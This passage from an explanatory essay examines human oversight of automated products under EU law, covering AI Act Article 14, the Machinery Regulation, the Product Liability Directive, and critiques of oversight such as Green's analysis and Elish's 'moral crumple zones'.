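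Under paragraph 3, oversight must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The provider can build the oversight measures into the product or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses the product. Paragraph 4 lists what the people overseeing the system must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The last column applies the list to the boiler.

| Point | What the overseer must be able to do | With the boiler |
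|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults | Know which blockages it may miss |
| (b) | Stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much | Remember that silence does not prove the flue is clear |
| (c) | Interpret its output correctly | Tell a blocked flue from a dirty sensor |
| (d) | Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Restart the boiler after a false alarm |
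| (e) | Intervene, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or similar | Shut the boiler down |

Paragraph 5 is stricter but covers only remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before the deployer acts on it.

Point (b) singles out systems that give information or recommendations, so the Act treats advice itself as a danger. But a person can remain aware of automation bias and still give in to it, as many of the capsule students did despite a warning. Practice with an aid that fails would probably help more.

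Article 14 sets no minimum time for an intervention and, unlike the FAA's standard on automation, has no explicit exception for products that act too fast for anyone to stop. An implanted defibrillator cannot wait for a person's decision, so the exception has to come from the phrase "as appropriate and proportionate". The same phrase would presumably let a boiler's designer disable the restart button while the flue is blocked.

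The larger gap is in oversight at home. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but the Act's definition of a deployer excludes anyone who uses a system in a personal, non-professional activity. A company that manages the boilers in 200 rented flats may therefore have to appoint a trained person, while a householder has no such duty and nobody has to train her. The manufacturer must still design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, but the Act does not guarantee that anyone in the home will be competent to do so.

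### Machines that change their own behaviour

From 20 January 2027 the EU's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, replaces a directive from 2006. It covers industrial robots, mobile machines and some garden equipment, and it has special requirements for machines with "self-evolving behaviour", meaning that their logic can develop while they operate with some autonomy. Suppose a robotic mower uses machine learning to recognise people and stop its blade. If the mower qualifies, its manufacturer has to meet these requirements:

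- The risk assessment must cover the ways in which the mower's behaviour can foreseeably change over its life.
- The control system must not make the mower act outside its defined task or the area where it may move.
- The mower must be able to record data about its safety-related decisions, and the records must last a year.
- It must be possible at all times to correct the mower so that it stays safe.
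- Where relevant, the mower must communicate what it is going to do, and why, in a way that its operator can understand.

An outside body must also assess safety functions that rely on self-evolving machine learning. The regulation does not make clear whether this includes a mower that was trained at the factory to recognise people and never learns again. It does not specify who must be able to correct the machine, or how quickly.

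Its rules on autonomous mobile machines are more precise about supervision. Where a machine needs a remote supervisor, she must get an accurate view of what it is doing and an alert when she has to step in. She can start it, stop it or send it to a safe position. The machine must not operate in autonomous mode when the supervisory function is off. Requiring supervision but keeping the supervisor's job narrow is more realistic than expecting her to correct a complicated decision at the last moment.

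Before the Omnibus, a manufacturer would have had to follow both the AI Act's high-risk rules and the Machinery Regulation. The European Union has moved machinery to the part of the AI Act's product list to which only a few of the Act's articles apply directly. The Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. According to Eurogip's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, a manufacturer should in principle no longer need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

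In the meantime, manufacturers will have to work from the Machinery Regulation's own requirements. Before the final text appeared, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advised companies to base their risk assessments on current technical standards until new ones arrive, and to take account of the latest science to avoid liability.

The change may still weaken oversight. The requirements that the Commission must carry over include Article 14, which covers design for human oversight, and the duties to keep logs, monitor machines after sale and report serious incidents. They do not include Article 26, which requires deployers to appoint competent people to oversee the system. The omission is odd because designing a machine for human oversight is of little use without someone competent to oversee it. The loss may be small in a factory, though, because workplace safety law already requires employers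 to train staff who use machinery.

### Who pays after an update

Safety rules mostly apply before a product is sold, while liability rules matter once somebody gets hurt. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, replaces rules from 1985. It treats software as a product, whether built into a device or supplied separately, but excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. An injured person does not have to show that the manufacturer was careless.

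Responsibility under the directive depends heavily on control, which a manufacturer keeps after the sale if it can still send updates to the product. Suppose a company sells a boiler in 2027 and changes its threshold by remote update in 2029. With the new threshold, the boiler fails to detect a blocked flue, and carbon monoxide injures the householder and her guest. Under the 1985 rules, the company could have argued that the boiler was safe when it left the factory. That defence now fails if the defect came from an update under the company's control, or from the lack of an update that the boiler needed to stay safe.

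The directive does not itself require companies to keep issuing updates. A company may avoid liability if it supplied a safety update and the owner never installed it. Claims normally expire ten years after the product first goes on the market, and some boilers and thermostats last longer.

Suppose the boiler had also sounded a warning, which the householder ignored. A court could reduce her compensation because she was partly at fault, but the manufacturer would still owe the guest the full amount. It could then try to recover a share from the householder. In the Florida Autopilot case, by contrast, the driver's share of the fault reduced the compensation Tesla had to pay. The European rule seems better for a bystander, who chose neither the product nor the person supervising it.

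The directive also makes it easier to prove a claim. The evidence about an automatic action is often in the manufacturer's logs, and a court can order the company to disclose it. If the technology's complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the injured person can show that the product was likely defective, or that the defect likely caused the harm, and the court can then presume it. The manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption.

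The directive applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. This date appears to stand, since the Omnibus amends only the AI Act, the Machinery Regulation and a regulation on civil aviation. National parliaments still have to put the directive into their own law, and if a country does so late, its courts could have to apply the old rules for a while.

### Overseers who cannot do the job

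Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, attacks the assumption behind many oversight rules in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies. Some restrict decisions that a computer makes alone, others protect an official's discretion to depart from the computer's advice, and others require "meaningful" human involvement. His argument has four steps:

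1. The policies let governments use algorithms on condition that people oversee them.
2. Experiments show that people are bad at judging an algorithm's quality, miss its errors and often overrule it when it is right.
3. Oversight therefore fails to provide the protection that justified using the algorithm.
4. Its presence still reassures the public, so agencies can adopt faulty systems and shift responsibility to the staff who oversee them.

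Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review and approve the plan before the agency went ahead.

The experiments and road studies in earlier sections support his second step for products too. His fourth step also has parallels outside government. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology. The system recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments in a number of cases. Its providers relied on doctors to catch the errors, but many of the doctors had too little time or understanding of the system to challenge it.

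But Green's argument is weaker against a stop button than against a duty to evaluate recommendations. A welfare official has to know more than the algorithm about a particular case and may never learn which of them was right, whereas a factory worker who sees a robot arm pinning a colleague only has to press the button. Green's evidence is therefore a bigger problem for points (a) to (c) of Article 14, which cover understanding and interpretation, than for point (e), which covers the power to halt a machine.

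The AI Act is also less open to the criticism that it legitimises bad systems than a policy that relies on oversight alone, because it has separate requirements for risk management, accuracy and robustness. Providers must meet these requirements even when a person oversees the system. The danger is that a company will count on the overseer when it assesses the remaining risk, as Boeing counted on pilots to stop MCAS.

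### Blame for the nearest person

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish named the shifting of responsibility after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone is a person who is blamed for a system's failure despite having limited control over it. In Elish's words, quoted by the EDPS, this protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator".

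One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice disrupted its speed readings and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots mishandled the aircraft and stalled it. Elish argues that public accounts concentrated on their mistakes, although years of reliable automation had left them little practice at taking over when it failed.

The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, is an even clearer example. A self-driving test car killed a pedestrian while its safety driver was watching a television programme on her phone. According to the EDPS, US investigators found that her distraction kept her from acting in time and that Uber had not done enough to make sure she was supervising the car. Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

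Uber's safety driver was at fault, even if she was also a moral crumple zone, because her job was to watch the road and she didn't. But Uber chose to depend on one bored person and had ways to check whether she was paying attention. Only she faced criminal charges, which gave the company little reason to design a better job. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act shifts responsibility to the company only for authorised self-driving cars.

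### What effective oversight needs

The EDPS shares many of these doubts, but concludes that oversight should be better and not that it should disappear. Drawing on work by Sterz and colleagues, it sets out four conditions for oversight to be effective:

- **Means to intervene.** The system lets the operator step in and override it when necessary.
- **Information.** The operator has what she needs to understand and evaluate its decisions.
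- **Agency.** She has real authority to overrule it. Advisers in Poland's job centres could formally change an algorithm's classification of a jobseeker, but some managers discouraged or banned changes.
- **Fitting intentions.** She wants to prevent harm. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were supposed to review automatic debt notices, but their targets rewarded them for the number they issued.

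The last two conditions add to Article 14, which mainly covers what the system enables a person to do. Even a perfect override is useless if the operator's boss will punish her for using it. These conditions also suit employees better than householders. For example, a speeding driver is free to obey the limit but may want to get home early, and he would then use an override for a purpose its designers did not want.

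The EDPS also proposes that if operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume that the system is automatic and arrange oversight accordingly. The EU's highest court reasoned similarly in the 2023 SCHUFA case. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision under data protection law if a lender draws strongly on the score to accept or refuse a customer.

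This approach depends on what people do, whereas the FDA's fourth criterion depends on what software enables them to do. It would cover a recommendation that nearly everyone follows, but it is harder to apply before a sale, and agreement alone does not prove that people have stopped using their own judgment. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. The police may have deferred to the system, or they may have checked its recommendations and agreed.

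The EDPS's main argument for human intervention is that an operator may be able to stop an error while the system is running, before it harms anyone, whereas an audit finds the error only afterwards. Designers also cannot foresee every situation, and a system may not detect that it has reached its limits. These are good reasons to let an operator intervene, even if she will often miss the problem.

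They are not reasons to assume that she will succeed. Suppose a machine fails dangerously 100 times in a million operations. If its designers assume that supervisors stop 90% of those failures, they expect 10 accidents. If supervisors actually stop 10%, there will be 90. The stop button still prevents 10 accidents and is worth having, as long as pressing it wrongly does not cause more than that. But a regulator who approved the machine based on the designers' estimate would have made a serious mistake.

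A regulator could ask for measurements of how often human supervisors notice problems. At airport X-ray machines, software inserts fake weapons into the images of bags and immediately tells screeners whether they spotted them. The EDPS recommends this to keep operators alert, and the technique also measures how often they notice a threat. A factory or hospital could test its supervisors in a similar way. Faking an emergency on a motorway would be unsafe, so a car manufacturer would have to measure drivers in simulators and on test tracks before relying on them.
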